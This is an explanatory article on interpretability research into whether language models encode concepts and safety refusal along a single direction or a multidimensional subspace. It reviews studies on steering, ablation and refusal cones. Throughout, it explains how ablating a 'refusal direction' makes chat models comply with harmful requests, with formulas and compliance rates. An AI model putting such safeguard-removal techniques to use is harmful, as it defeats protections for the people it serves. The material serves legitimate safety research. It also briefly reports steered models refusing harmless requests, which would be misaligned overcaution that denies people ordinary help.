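# Single directions or subspaces: how language models represent concepts and behaviours

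## What a direction and a subspace are, and what counts as evidence for each

A large language model turns each input token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. Much of their work assumes that a concept, such as whether a text is in French, or a behaviour, such as refusing a request, corresponds to a single direction in the space of these lists. Since 2024 a growing number of researchers have argued that some concepts and behaviours take up several dimensions, forming a plane, a cone, a circle or a larger subspace. The two sides often measure different things and call them both "dimension", so the definitions matter more here than usual.

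### Activations, directions and subspaces

The list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer is an activation. It has as many entries as the model is wide, commonly a few thousand, and one can treat it as a point in a space of that many dimensions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. As Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write it, leaving out normalisation, a layer changes the activation xᵢ of the i-th token in two steps:

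yᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from the tokens up to and including the i-th. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the activation into a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product r · x is a single number that measures how far an activation x extends along a direction r. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of one or more directions. Its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to span it, so a line has dimension one and a plane has dimension two.

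### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation such as male/female corresponded to a roughly constant offset between the word vectors a language model had learned. For example, King − Man + Woman gives a vector very close to Queen. The regularity was less consistent than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

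Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but not everyone means the same thing by it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings. On the subspace reading, the differences between paired words (woman and man, queen and king) all lie along one line. On the measurement reading, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can detect the concept. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

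They then proved how the three connect at the model's last layer. There the probability of a next word y after a context x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's vector in the unembedding. The logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" is therefore λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all such differences point the same way, along a vector γ_W, the log-odds of the female word are a positive multiple of λ(x) · γ_W, and γ_W serves as a probe. Changing the gender of the next word generally requires adding a different vector, which must have a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French against English. The two vectors coincide only under the "causal inner product", a rule for measuring angles that makes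 independently varying concepts perpendicular. Experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 supported this for a range of word-pair concepts, though Lee and colleagues note a later objection that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions.

The proofs are narrower than their many citations imply. They concern binary concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and co-authors, later extended the account to categories, which it represents as polytopes. A concept with three values would then form a triangle, which lies in a plane. The proofs also hold only for the last layer, whereas experimenters mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list that mismatch as an open problem.

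The strong form of the hypothesis is that all features (the concepts or properties that a model represents) are linear directions, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes as almost certainly false for transformers. The weak form is that some features are linear directions. No counterexample can refute this, because a defender can always reply that the claim did not cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should specify one model, one layer, one concept and one set of inputs, and whether it concerns the formation of a representation (a probe can read it) or its use (the model's output depends on it).

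A linear feature can have more than one dimension. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that an influential definition from his own group had conflated linearity with one-dimensionality. Mathematical linearity requires that features combine by addition and that a longer vector means a more intense feature, and a feature that fills a plane can satisfy both conditions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word this way, for features that lie in a low-dimensional subspace but not on a line. As Olah points out, most of the evidence usually cited for directions therefore doesn't establish how many dimensions a feature has. Scaling one point of a multidimensional feature, such as Tuesday on a circle of weekdays, traces a ray with a fixed meaning, so someone who probes for Tuesday or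 steers towards it will find a direction that works. Olah's post is meant to be read like a colleague's informal remarks, but this argument depends only on the definitions.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The commonest way to obtain a direction for a behaviour is the difference in means. One runs the model on a set of prompts that show the behaviour and on a contrasting set that do not, and subtracts the averages:

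d = (average x over the first set) − (average x over the second set), r = d / |d|

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αd

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

To ablate a subspace, one writes k mutually perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ as the columns of a matrix V and removes the part along each:

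x′ = x − VVᵀx = x − (v₁ · x) v₁ − … − (vₖ · x) vₖ

Ablating the direction (1, 0, 0) from the activation (3, 4, 1) leaves (0, 4, 1). Ablating the plane of the first two axes leaves (0, 0, 1). The short formula, which subtracts the part along each direction, works only if the directions are perpendicular. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) span the same plane but aren't perpendicular. The activation extends 3 along the first and 5 along the second, and subtracting both parts gives (−3, 0, 1), which still lies partly in the plane. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) uses the general formula, which corrects for the overlap. For independent directions, it is x′ = x − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀx.

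Researchers usually treat steering as a test of sufficiency (does adding the direction produce the behaviour?) and ablation as a test of necessity (does the behaviour survive without it?). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) object in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two tests concern slightly different objects. Steering used the mean difference with its length, and a longer vector has a stronger effect, while ablation used only the line along it. Both operations are legitimate, but their joint success is weaker evidence for one underlying thing than it appears. Yao and colleagues also separate what depends on coordinates from what does not. An invertible linear change of coordinates can change lengths and angles, and therefore which part of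 x lies along r, but it preserves the dimension of a subspace, which makes dimension more robust in this respect than the angle between two directions.

### Adding several vectors is adding one

Suppose that someone has found k directions for a behaviour and steers with all of them, at strengths α₁ to αₖ. The intervention is

x′ = x + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

If the strengths are the same for every input, the sum is a fixed vector. Adding 2 times the first axis and 3 times the second is the same as adding the single vector (2, 3, 0), so steering along that one direction can produce identical outputs. Additive steering with fixed coefficients at one layer therefore cannot show that a behaviour needs more than one dimension, however many directions are summed.

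Several recent methods compute a subspace but steer with a single vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a "subspace vector" that combines k principal directions, weighted by the variance each explains, and is then rescaled to the length of the mean difference. For any k, the result is one vector per layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that finds a k-dimensional subspace and projects the target's displacement onto it, which also yields one vector. The strength of the shift varies with the size of each token's activation, but all the shifts lie on the same line. Wang and colleagues tried additive steering with one, two, three and five directions, and chose the coefficients once, on validation prompts. Their additive scores therefore compare single vectors chosen from increasingly large sets, and a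 higher score at a larger k means that they found a better vector. Any evidence their paper provides about dimension comes from its ablation experiments.

Ablation differs because the amount it removes depends on the input. Ablating the plane of the first two axes removes (3, 4, 0) from (3, 4, 1) and (−2, 1, 0) from (−2, 1, 5), and no single direction contains both removed vectors. Steering can have the same property if its coefficients vary with the context. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) distinguishes fitting one constant vector from fitting a shared subspace in which each context receives its own coefficients. However, a shift that varies between prompts is not enough to establish a subspace. *ORBIT* (2026) describes Vu and Nguyen's angular steering, which rotates each activation within a plane formed by one chosen direction and the rest of that activation. The shift varies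 between prompts even though the experimenter supplied a single direction.

Evidence for several dimensions therefore has to show that ablating the subspace, or steering in it with varying coefficients, succeeds where the best single direction fails. The difference in means is only one candidate for the best direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to train single refusal directions that, on average, worked better than the difference in means when subtracted from activations. The trained directions also did less damage to the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Ablating more dimensions also removes more information unrelated to the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated three or five dimensions from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, its answers began to lose coherence. If a model stops refusing only because it produces gibberish, that is not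 evidence that refusal occupies several dimensions.

### Four questions about dimension

The "dimension" of a concept can mean at least four different numbers: how many dimensions the activations vary in, how many a probe needs, how many an intervention needs, and how many the model's later computation uses. Papers on this subject tend to report "the dimension" as if there were only one.

Variation in activations is the easiest evidence to measure and the least informative, since activations also vary with topic, length and style. Even when the variation lies neatly in a plane, that plane may contain two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They count a feature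 as truly multidimensional only if it cannot be split in either way.

A linear probe for a yes/no concept consists of one direction and a threshold, so its success shows that one dimension is enough to read the concept. Other dimensions may carry the same information, and a central question in work on erasing gender is how many dimensions a researcher must remove before every probe fails. A failed probe doesn't prove that the concept needs more dimensions, because the model may represent the same information linearly under a different description. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white stones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%.

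The direction used to read a concept may also differ from the one that encodes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy". If the model adds (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for cat, 0 for happy and 1 for both together. It therefore detects cat correctly in every case, even though it points in a different direction from (1, 0), the vector that represents cat.

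The directions an intervention needs depend on the intervention and the prompts. It is harder to determine which directions the later computation uses, because a vector can change the output even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on it. *Talking Heads* found evidence of such use: earlier layers write into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, one of them three-dimensional in GPT-2, and later layers read from them. Interventions that swap part of one input's activation into another also test what the later computation uses, but they have their own difficulties.

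Finding many vectors that steer a behaviour does not show that the behaviour has more than one dimension. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note that, for small shifts, adding a vector v changes the logits by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that summarises the later layers. If J sends some vector u to zero, then v, v + u and v + 2u all steer alike, so a single dimension of real effect can yield endless working vectors. They tested this on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. In a broader test with 50 random vectors, sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama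 exceeded that threshold, at 0.24 to 0.29. The algebraic argument does not depend on these results, which leave room for doubt. The random vectors had length one, while the steering vector was a raw mean difference, so the added vectors may have been small by comparison. The test would also count two vectors as equivalent if both barely moved the trait.

A toy model shows how the four answers can differ. Each of its activations consists of three numbers. The first is 1 for requests about weapons, and the second is 1 for requests about fraud; each is otherwise 0. The third tracks prompt length and ranges from −1 to 1 for every kind of request. Later layers produce a refusal whenever the first or second number exceeds 0.4.

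The activations vary in three dimensions, but the later computation uses only two because it ignores length. A probe needs only one, because it can add the first two numbers and check whether the sum exceeds 0.5. Steering also needs only one, because adding (1, 0, 0) makes the model refuse harmless requests and subtracting (1, 1, 0) stops every refusal. Stopping every refusal by ablation takes two. With equally many requests of each kind, the difference in means points along (1, 1, 0), and ablating it turns a weapons request of average length from (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the model still refuses. Ablating any other single direction also fails. Ablating a unit vector (a, b, c) leaves a first number of 1 − a² for that weapons request and a second number of 1 − b² for the matching fraud request. Because a² + b² is at most 1, at least one of these numbers is 0.5 or higher, so the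 model still refuses that request.

Suppose only the prompts change, so that every harmful request now raises both numbers to 1. Ablating the single direction along (1, 1, 0) then sets both to zero and ends all refusals, even though the later layers are unchanged and still use two dimensions.

### Tools for finding subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) can both extract directions from contrast pairs. One subtracts the activation of each neutral prompt from that of its partner, stacks the differences in a matrix and finds the directions along which they are largest or most spread out. PCA first subtracts the average difference, a step that is optional for SVD. If every pair differed by the same vector, SVD without this step would recover the vector's direction, but PCA would find no direction because subtracting the average would leave only zeros.

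Clustering sorts the same differences into k groups and takes the centre of each group as a direction. With k = 1, the only centre is the difference in means, as Wang and colleagues point out. The span of the centres for k = 3 may not contain the centres for k = 2, so a score can change with k for reasons other than the added dimension.

Gradient-based search chooses a direction by its effect on the model's behaviour rather than by the spread of the data. Wollschläger and colleagues define a loss that is low when ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then adjust the direction until the loss is low. The same procedure can optimise several directions at once. It finds vectors that produce the desired effects, but the model may not use some of them when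 nobody intervenes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Training penalizes every active latent, so the SAE tends to cover a plane with many similar latents that fire one at a time rather than two that fire together. Engels and colleagues therefore group latents that point in similar directions, rebuild the activations from one group alone, and test whether the rebuilt activations split into simpler features.

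## Refusing harmful requests: the case for one direction

Developers fine-tune chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* grew out of a search for the "refusal circuit", the attention heads and neurons that produce refusals. An April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes that search. The researchers could make out the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request all produce one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

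Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later said he had thought it was standard wisdom at the time that most concepts were single directions. The paper became the usual reference for that view and the starting point for most later work on how many dimensions refusal occupies.

### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from public safety test sets and 128 ordinary instructions, and set aside another 32 of each for validation. They computed the difference in means at each layer and at several token positions, which gave them many candidate vectors. They then compared the candidates on the validation prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal, among those that could also induce refusal and had little effect on the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Their claim therefore applies to the best candidate, not to every difference in means. Wollschläger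 and colleagues later found that for many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most candidates were unusable because their side effects were too large.

In the first test, the team ablated the chosen direction throughout the network, so that no layer could write to it, and gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that ranges from disinformation to physical harm. They measured a refusal score, the share of responses that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a safety score, the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged safe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, ablation cut the refusal score from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the responses after ablation therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. Some of these may be refusals in unusual words, or answers too vague to do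 harm, so the fall in the refusal score somewhat overstates how fully the model complied.

In the second test, the team added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. The team found this less surprising than stopping refusal. Their post cites earlier work in which adding a harmfulness direction raised refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in Vicuna, an open chat model. Stopping refusal in open-ended answers was newer. An earlier attempt with a direction taken from multiple-choice answers had changed the models' choices but had not stopped them from refusing in free text.

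Both effects appeared in all 13 chat models that the team examined, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Llama-2 models were a partial exception, because after ablation they refused far more often with their default system prompt than without it. This prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, tells the model to avoid harmful content. An explicit instruction can apparently still lead a model to refuse after the direction is ablated, which suggests that refusal does not depend on that direction alone.

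The post offers a further argument that is weaker than it looks. When the team applied PCA to the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, the first component alone separated the two groups, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. They called this strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. But PCA would give much the same picture for any two groups that lie far apart. If two groups of equal size have the same internal spread Σ and their averages differ by a vector d, the covariance of all the activations together is

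Σ + ddᵀ/4

When d is long compared with the spread, the second term dominates and the first component points almost exactly along d, however many dimensions the later layers use. The plot shows that one dimension is enough to tell harmful from harmless prompts, but not that the model uses only that dimension to refuse. Evidence for the claim about refusal has to come from the ablation result alone.

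### Side effects and replications

The loss of refusals would be weak evidence for a refusal direction if ablation had damaged the models in general. Arditi and colleagues found that, except in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, scores on general benchmarks after ablation stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original scores. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The team noted that this benchmark includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

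That explanation covers only part of the loss. On seven models, most of them newer, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Ablating directions they had trained by gradient descent lowered the same models' scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points and suppressed refusal about as well. If the loss of refusals alone explained the drops, both kinds of direction should have lowered scores equally. The difference in means therefore probably contains some content that refusal does not need.

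Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, repeated the difference-in-means experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. With the vector added, the models refused 97 to 100% of 100 harmless requests, and with it subtracted, they complied with 80 to 85% of 100 harmful ones. Although this experiment subtracted the vector instead of ablating it, the results again show that one vector can change most decisions from compliance to refusal or the reverse.

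Smaller models may be less uniform. *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs* (2026), an informal replication, found that one model fitted the original account well. With the best direction, compliance reached about 91% and benchmark scores fell by around 1%. The same procedure gave a different result on Llama-3.2-1B, which the author described as a low-rank subspace. One report is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 13 models in the 2024 study represent all others. Arditi's team also cautioned that larger models, or models fine-tuned in other ways, might not follow the pattern.

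### Steering dimensionality

None of these experiments tried to find out whether a second direction would have added anything. In 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed a way to measure that. One extracts a k-dimensional subspace for a behaviour, scores how well steering and ablation control the behaviour with it, and repeats this for larger k. The behaviour is "t-dim steerable" if both scores improve (or at least do not fall) up to dimension t and then level off:

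S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Here S(k) stands for either score. The steering dimensionality is the smallest dimension that gives reliable control.

When t is 1, the first condition holds automatically, because there is no k below 1. The result then depends on whether the curve levels off and whether control is reliable. The definition needs the reliability requirement because a behaviour that no subspace could influence would also produce a level curve. The paper gives no numerical threshold for reliable control or for how close two scores must be to count as equal, so applying the definition requires some judgement.

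The result also depends on how one extracts the subspaces. In the toy model described earlier, ablation had to remove two directions, one for weapons and one for fraud, to stop every refusal. Prompt length did not affect refusal. Suppose that lengths vary evenly over their range and that a researcher pairs harmful with harmless prompts at random. The differences within pairs then have a mean square of 2/3 along the length axis, but only 1/2 along any direction in the plane of weapons and fraud. SVD would therefore pick length first, and ablation would not stop every refusal until k = 3. The measured dimensionality is thus an upper bound, because a better choice of directions might need fewer. A result of one is less open to this error than a result of five, because no smaller number is possible. It could still be too low if the experiment missed a real improvement at higher k.

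To study refusal that comes from safety training, Wang and colleagues built 200 contrast pairs from harmful and harmless requests. They extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions with K-means clustering, PCA and SVD, and tested them on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested addition on 50 harmless requests and ablation on 50 harmful requests, first without and then with an instruction to decline harmful requests. They sampled three responses per prompt. In two further settings, they prompted the model to refuse everything. These settings concern refusal outside safety, where even five dimensions did not give reliable control.

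Another language model judged every response twice, for refusal and for coherence. If M is 1 for a response that refuses and Q is 1 for a response that is coherent, each otherwise 0, the scores are

additive score = average of M × Q

ablation score = average of (1 − M) × Q

Gibberish therefore counts as a failure in both tests, a safeguard that phrase matching lacks. However, the judge rejected responses as incoherent only if they were severely repetitive, made no sense or gave no meaningful answer, so a brief or incorrect answer to a harmful request still counted as successful ablation.

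On both models, steering with a single direction came close to the best additive score, and larger subspaces improved it little. Ablating a single direction also suppressed refusal of harmful requests on both models, even when the prompt explicitly told the model to decline them. This last result differs from what was found for Llama-2 under its default system prompt, though the models and instructions were also different.

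### How much the re-test establishes

The additive scores of Wang and colleagues compare only single vectors, so they provide almost no evidence about how many dimensions refusal needs. The level curve would look the same if refusal needed several dimensions but one vector could trigger it, as in the toy model, so the conclusion depends on the ablation curves.

The ablation results are less complete than the design suggests. Ablating three or five dimensions made Qwen2.5-3B less coherent, which lowered its score (these points are grey in the plots). The drop therefore doesn't show whether the extra directions would have removed more refusals if the model had stayed coherent. For Qwen, the usable comparison is between one and two dimensions. Only the Llama-3.1-8B results fully test whether the effect of ablation levels off as dimensions are added.

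With fifty prompts per setting, the experiment could also miss a small improvement. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points if the three responses to a prompt always agree, and about 2.5 if they are independent. Two such rates would have to differ by roughly 7 to 12 points to stand out clearly from noise, though using the same prompts at every k may reduce that threshold somewhat. The data therefore rule out a large benefit from a second direction, such as the toy model would show, but a second direction could still matter for one harmful request in twenty.

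Some evidence suggests that extra directions help. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), which selects directions by another method, found that ablating five worked better than ablating one on some Qwen models, while ablating random directions left refusal unchanged on the larger ones. With this method, then, ablation can keep becoming more effective as directions are added. This does not refute the one-dimensional result, because a better single direction might close the gap.

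All three extraction methods gave effective control on Qwen, but only K-means and SVD were listed as effective on Llama. PCA discards the average difference, which is the vector that worked in 2024, and keeps only the variation between pairs, which may reflect the topic of a request more than the decision to refuse. PCA's failure on Llama is therefore weak evidence about the dimension of refusal, and its success on Qwen suggests that the pairs there also varied in how strongly they evoked refusal.

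### Sufficient, but not the only one

More than one direction can control refusal. Wang and colleagues obtained comparable control on Qwen2.5-3B from differently constructed subspaces, and Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that act on refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes geometrically distinct directions that have much the same effect when used for steering.

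Cheng and colleagues examined why different vectors can have the same effect. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the difference in means with two trained vectors, one trained to predict the text of suitable responses and the other to prefer one kind of response over its opposite. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of about 84 to 65 degrees). They then traced which connections between later components carried each vector's effect. For the difference in means, 8 to 11% of the connections, depending on the model, were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The connections found for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and one vector still worked well when only the connections found for another could respond to it. Random sets with twice as many connections recovered less than 10% of the effect.

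These results fit a one-dimensional account better than the wide angles suggest. Suppose that the later layers respond only to a single direction e, and that two steering vectors of length one each have a component a along e. If the remaining parts of the two vectors have no effect and are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the vectors is a². A cosine of 0.10 then requires a to be only about 0.32, and a longer steering vector can make up for this small component. Two nearly perpendicular vectors could therefore work through the same single dimension. The circuits do not prove that they do, because each connection carries a full vector, and two different directions can travel along the same connections.

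Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set about 85% of the steering vectors' entries to zero on Gemma, and 96% on Llama, and keep most of the effect. The three vectors shared more of their remaining entries than chance would predict, and the authors infer a shared low-dimensional subspace. "Dimension" here means one entry in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. Four percent of Llama's 3,072 entries is still about 120, so the finding is compatible with a single effective direction, dozens, or anything in between.

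It is unclear what the direction represents, because the contrast sets differ both in whether the prompts are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge in their post that the "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger, or nothing that a person could name. One of their examples suggests harm. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, saying that this would be unethical and that machine learning could be used for malicious purposes. They also found the direction in base models, which have not yet had chat training, and this would be odd if it encoded only the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different places, and that steering along a harmfulness direction can itself produce refusals.

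A refusal presumably takes several steps, from recognising harm to deciding to decline to writing an apology. Blocking any one of them prevents the refusal, so ablation can show that a direction is necessary for refusing without showing that the model makes the decision along it. The other steps could occupy any number of dimensions. Arditi's team described their method as an "existence proof" that a working direction can be found, and acknowledged that they did not fully understand how a model computes it from a harmful request or turns it into the words of a refusal.

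Cheng and colleagues have since partly explained how adding a steering vector affects refusal. In a transformer, attention determines both which earlier tokens a layer draws on and what information it takes from them. Freezing the choice of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, whereas freezing the information reduced it by 64%. The steering vector therefore acts mainly by changing the information that attention passes on. Projecting the vector's contribution in individual attention heads onto the vocabulary yields words such as "forbidden" and "safety". These results come from models with an added vector, and ordinary refusal may not work the same way.

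## Refusal cones: many directions that act on one behaviour

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. In a 2025 paper at ICML, they reported finding such regions in every model they tested. A model whose refusals depended on only one dimension could produce most of the same results, though later papers cite them as evidence that refusal has several dimensions.

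### Training a direction on its effects

The search starts from two properties that a refusal direction should have. The first, "monotonic scaling", means that adding more of the direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it less likely. The second, "surgical ablation", means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless prompts.

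In symbols, the loss that Wollschläger and colleagues built from these properties has three terms:

L(r) = λ_abl · L_abl + λ_add · L_add + λ_ret · L_ret

The ablation term, L_abl, is low when ablating r makes an answer to a harmful prompt likely. The addition term, L_add, is low when adding r at one layer makes a refusal of a harmless prompt likely. The retain term, L_ret, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without ablation, which is zero if ablation doesn't change them. The three terms were weighted 1, 0.2 and 1, respectively. Training started from a random vector and rescaled it to length one after each step, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. It used 1,184 harmful prompts and 1,184 harmless ones.

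The loss also needs target texts, which the team generated using the difference-in-means direction. They ablated this direction to get harmful answers from the model and added it to get refusals of harmless prompts.

The trained directions' advantage over the difference in means was their smaller side effects on TruthfulQA. Ablating either kind of direction gave similar compliance rates on JailbreakBench, which differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in all seven models.

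The team also varied the relative weights of the ablation and addition terms on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. Compliance stayed above 80% when the addition term made up between a fifth and four fifths of their combined weight. When they trained a direction with the addition term but not the ablation term, ablating that direction gave only about 20% compliance. So removing a direction that can trigger refusal does not necessarily prevent refusal.

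### From one direction to a cone

To find a region instead of a single direction, Wollschläger and colleagues trained N perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, and required every combination of them with non-negative weights to have the two properties:

C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero}

This is a concept cone. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is an eighth of a three-dimensional space. At each training step, the procedure samples directions evenly from the cone, computes the three-part loss for these directions and the basis vectors, and updates the basis. It then makes the basis vectors perpendicular again to keep them from becoming nearly identical.

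A full subspace could not meet the requirement, because it contains −r for every r. If adding r makes refusal more likely, adding −r makes it less likely. A subspace also contains combinations with mixed signs, such as b₁ − b₂, where the effects cancel if b₁ and b₂ promote refusal equally. Ablating r has the same effect as ablating −r, since both lie on the same line, but ablating b₁ − b₂ may not reduce refusal, because that direction may contain nothing that matters for it.

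The team found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it, ablated them one at a time and measured compliance with harmful prompts. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective. This happened in all four Qwen 2.5 models tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but faster in the smaller ones. On their project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the team infers that cone dimension appears to be related to model size. They suggest that larger models have room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal because their activations have more entries. The largest of these Qwen models has 5,120 entries and the smallest has 1,536.

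Inducing refusal was easier than preventing it. Most of the sampled directions induced refusal when added to activations on harmless prompts, even in cones where ablating the weaker directions had failed to prevent it.

Another experiment tested whether different directions in a cone help with different prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, the team sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted only the most successful ablation for each prompt. For comparison, they ablated one trained direction and randomly sampled the same number of responses. The cone did better when there were few attempts, but with many attempts random variation mostly determined the outcome. The benefit grew with the cone's dimension and levelled off at four. At five, the weakest directions in this model's cone performed much worse, and the team concluded that the model probably doesn't support a larger cone.

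All of these tests ablate one direction at a time. They show that ablating any one of many directions suppresses refusal, but they don't test whether ablating a subspace works where ablating the best single direction fails.

### How one dimension can produce a cone

A model can have a two-dimensional refusal cone even when its refusal depends on only one number. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the model refuses exactly when the first exceeds 6. A harmful prompt produces the activation (10, 0). Ablating the direction (0.71, 0.71) turns this into (5, −5), and ablating (0.71, −0.71) turns it into (5, 5). Both leave a first coordinate of 5, so the model answers. The two directions are perpendicular, yet each "mediates refusal" by the ablation test. So does every direction between them, because those lie closer to the first axis and ablating them removes more of the first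 coordinate.

With three coordinates, three mutually perpendicular vectors can lie at equal angles to the first axis, each with a component of 1/√3 along it. Ablating any one of them removes a third of the first coordinate and leaves 6.67, which is above the threshold, so the model still refuses. Ablating a direction near the middle of the cone still stops the refusal. Cones in real models also begin to fail at their edges.

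The same calculation works for any N. If w is the one direction that the model reads and a harmful prompt's activation lies along it, ablating a unit vector r removes a share (r · w)² of the signal, while adding r shifts the signal by r · w. Spreading N basis vectors evenly around w gives these values:

| Dimension of the cone | Share removed by ablating a basis vector | Average share removed by ablating a sampled direction | Shift from adding a basis vector, relative to adding w |
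|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 45% |

The third column follows from averaging over all directions in the cone, which gives (1 + 2(N − 1)/π)/N. As N grows, a typical direction keeps most of its effect, while the basis vectors, which are the weakest directions, lose most of theirs. Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same pattern and added the separate loss on the basis vectors because these tend to degrade first. The table also explains why refusal is easier to induce than to prevent, since a basis vector's effect shrinks as 1/√N under addition but as 1/N under ablation. In the example, suppose harmless prompts sit at 1 on the first axis, so the difference in means has length 9. Adding any of the three basis vectors at that strength raises the first coordinate to about 6.2 and triggers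 a refusal, even though ablating the same vector fails to prevent one.

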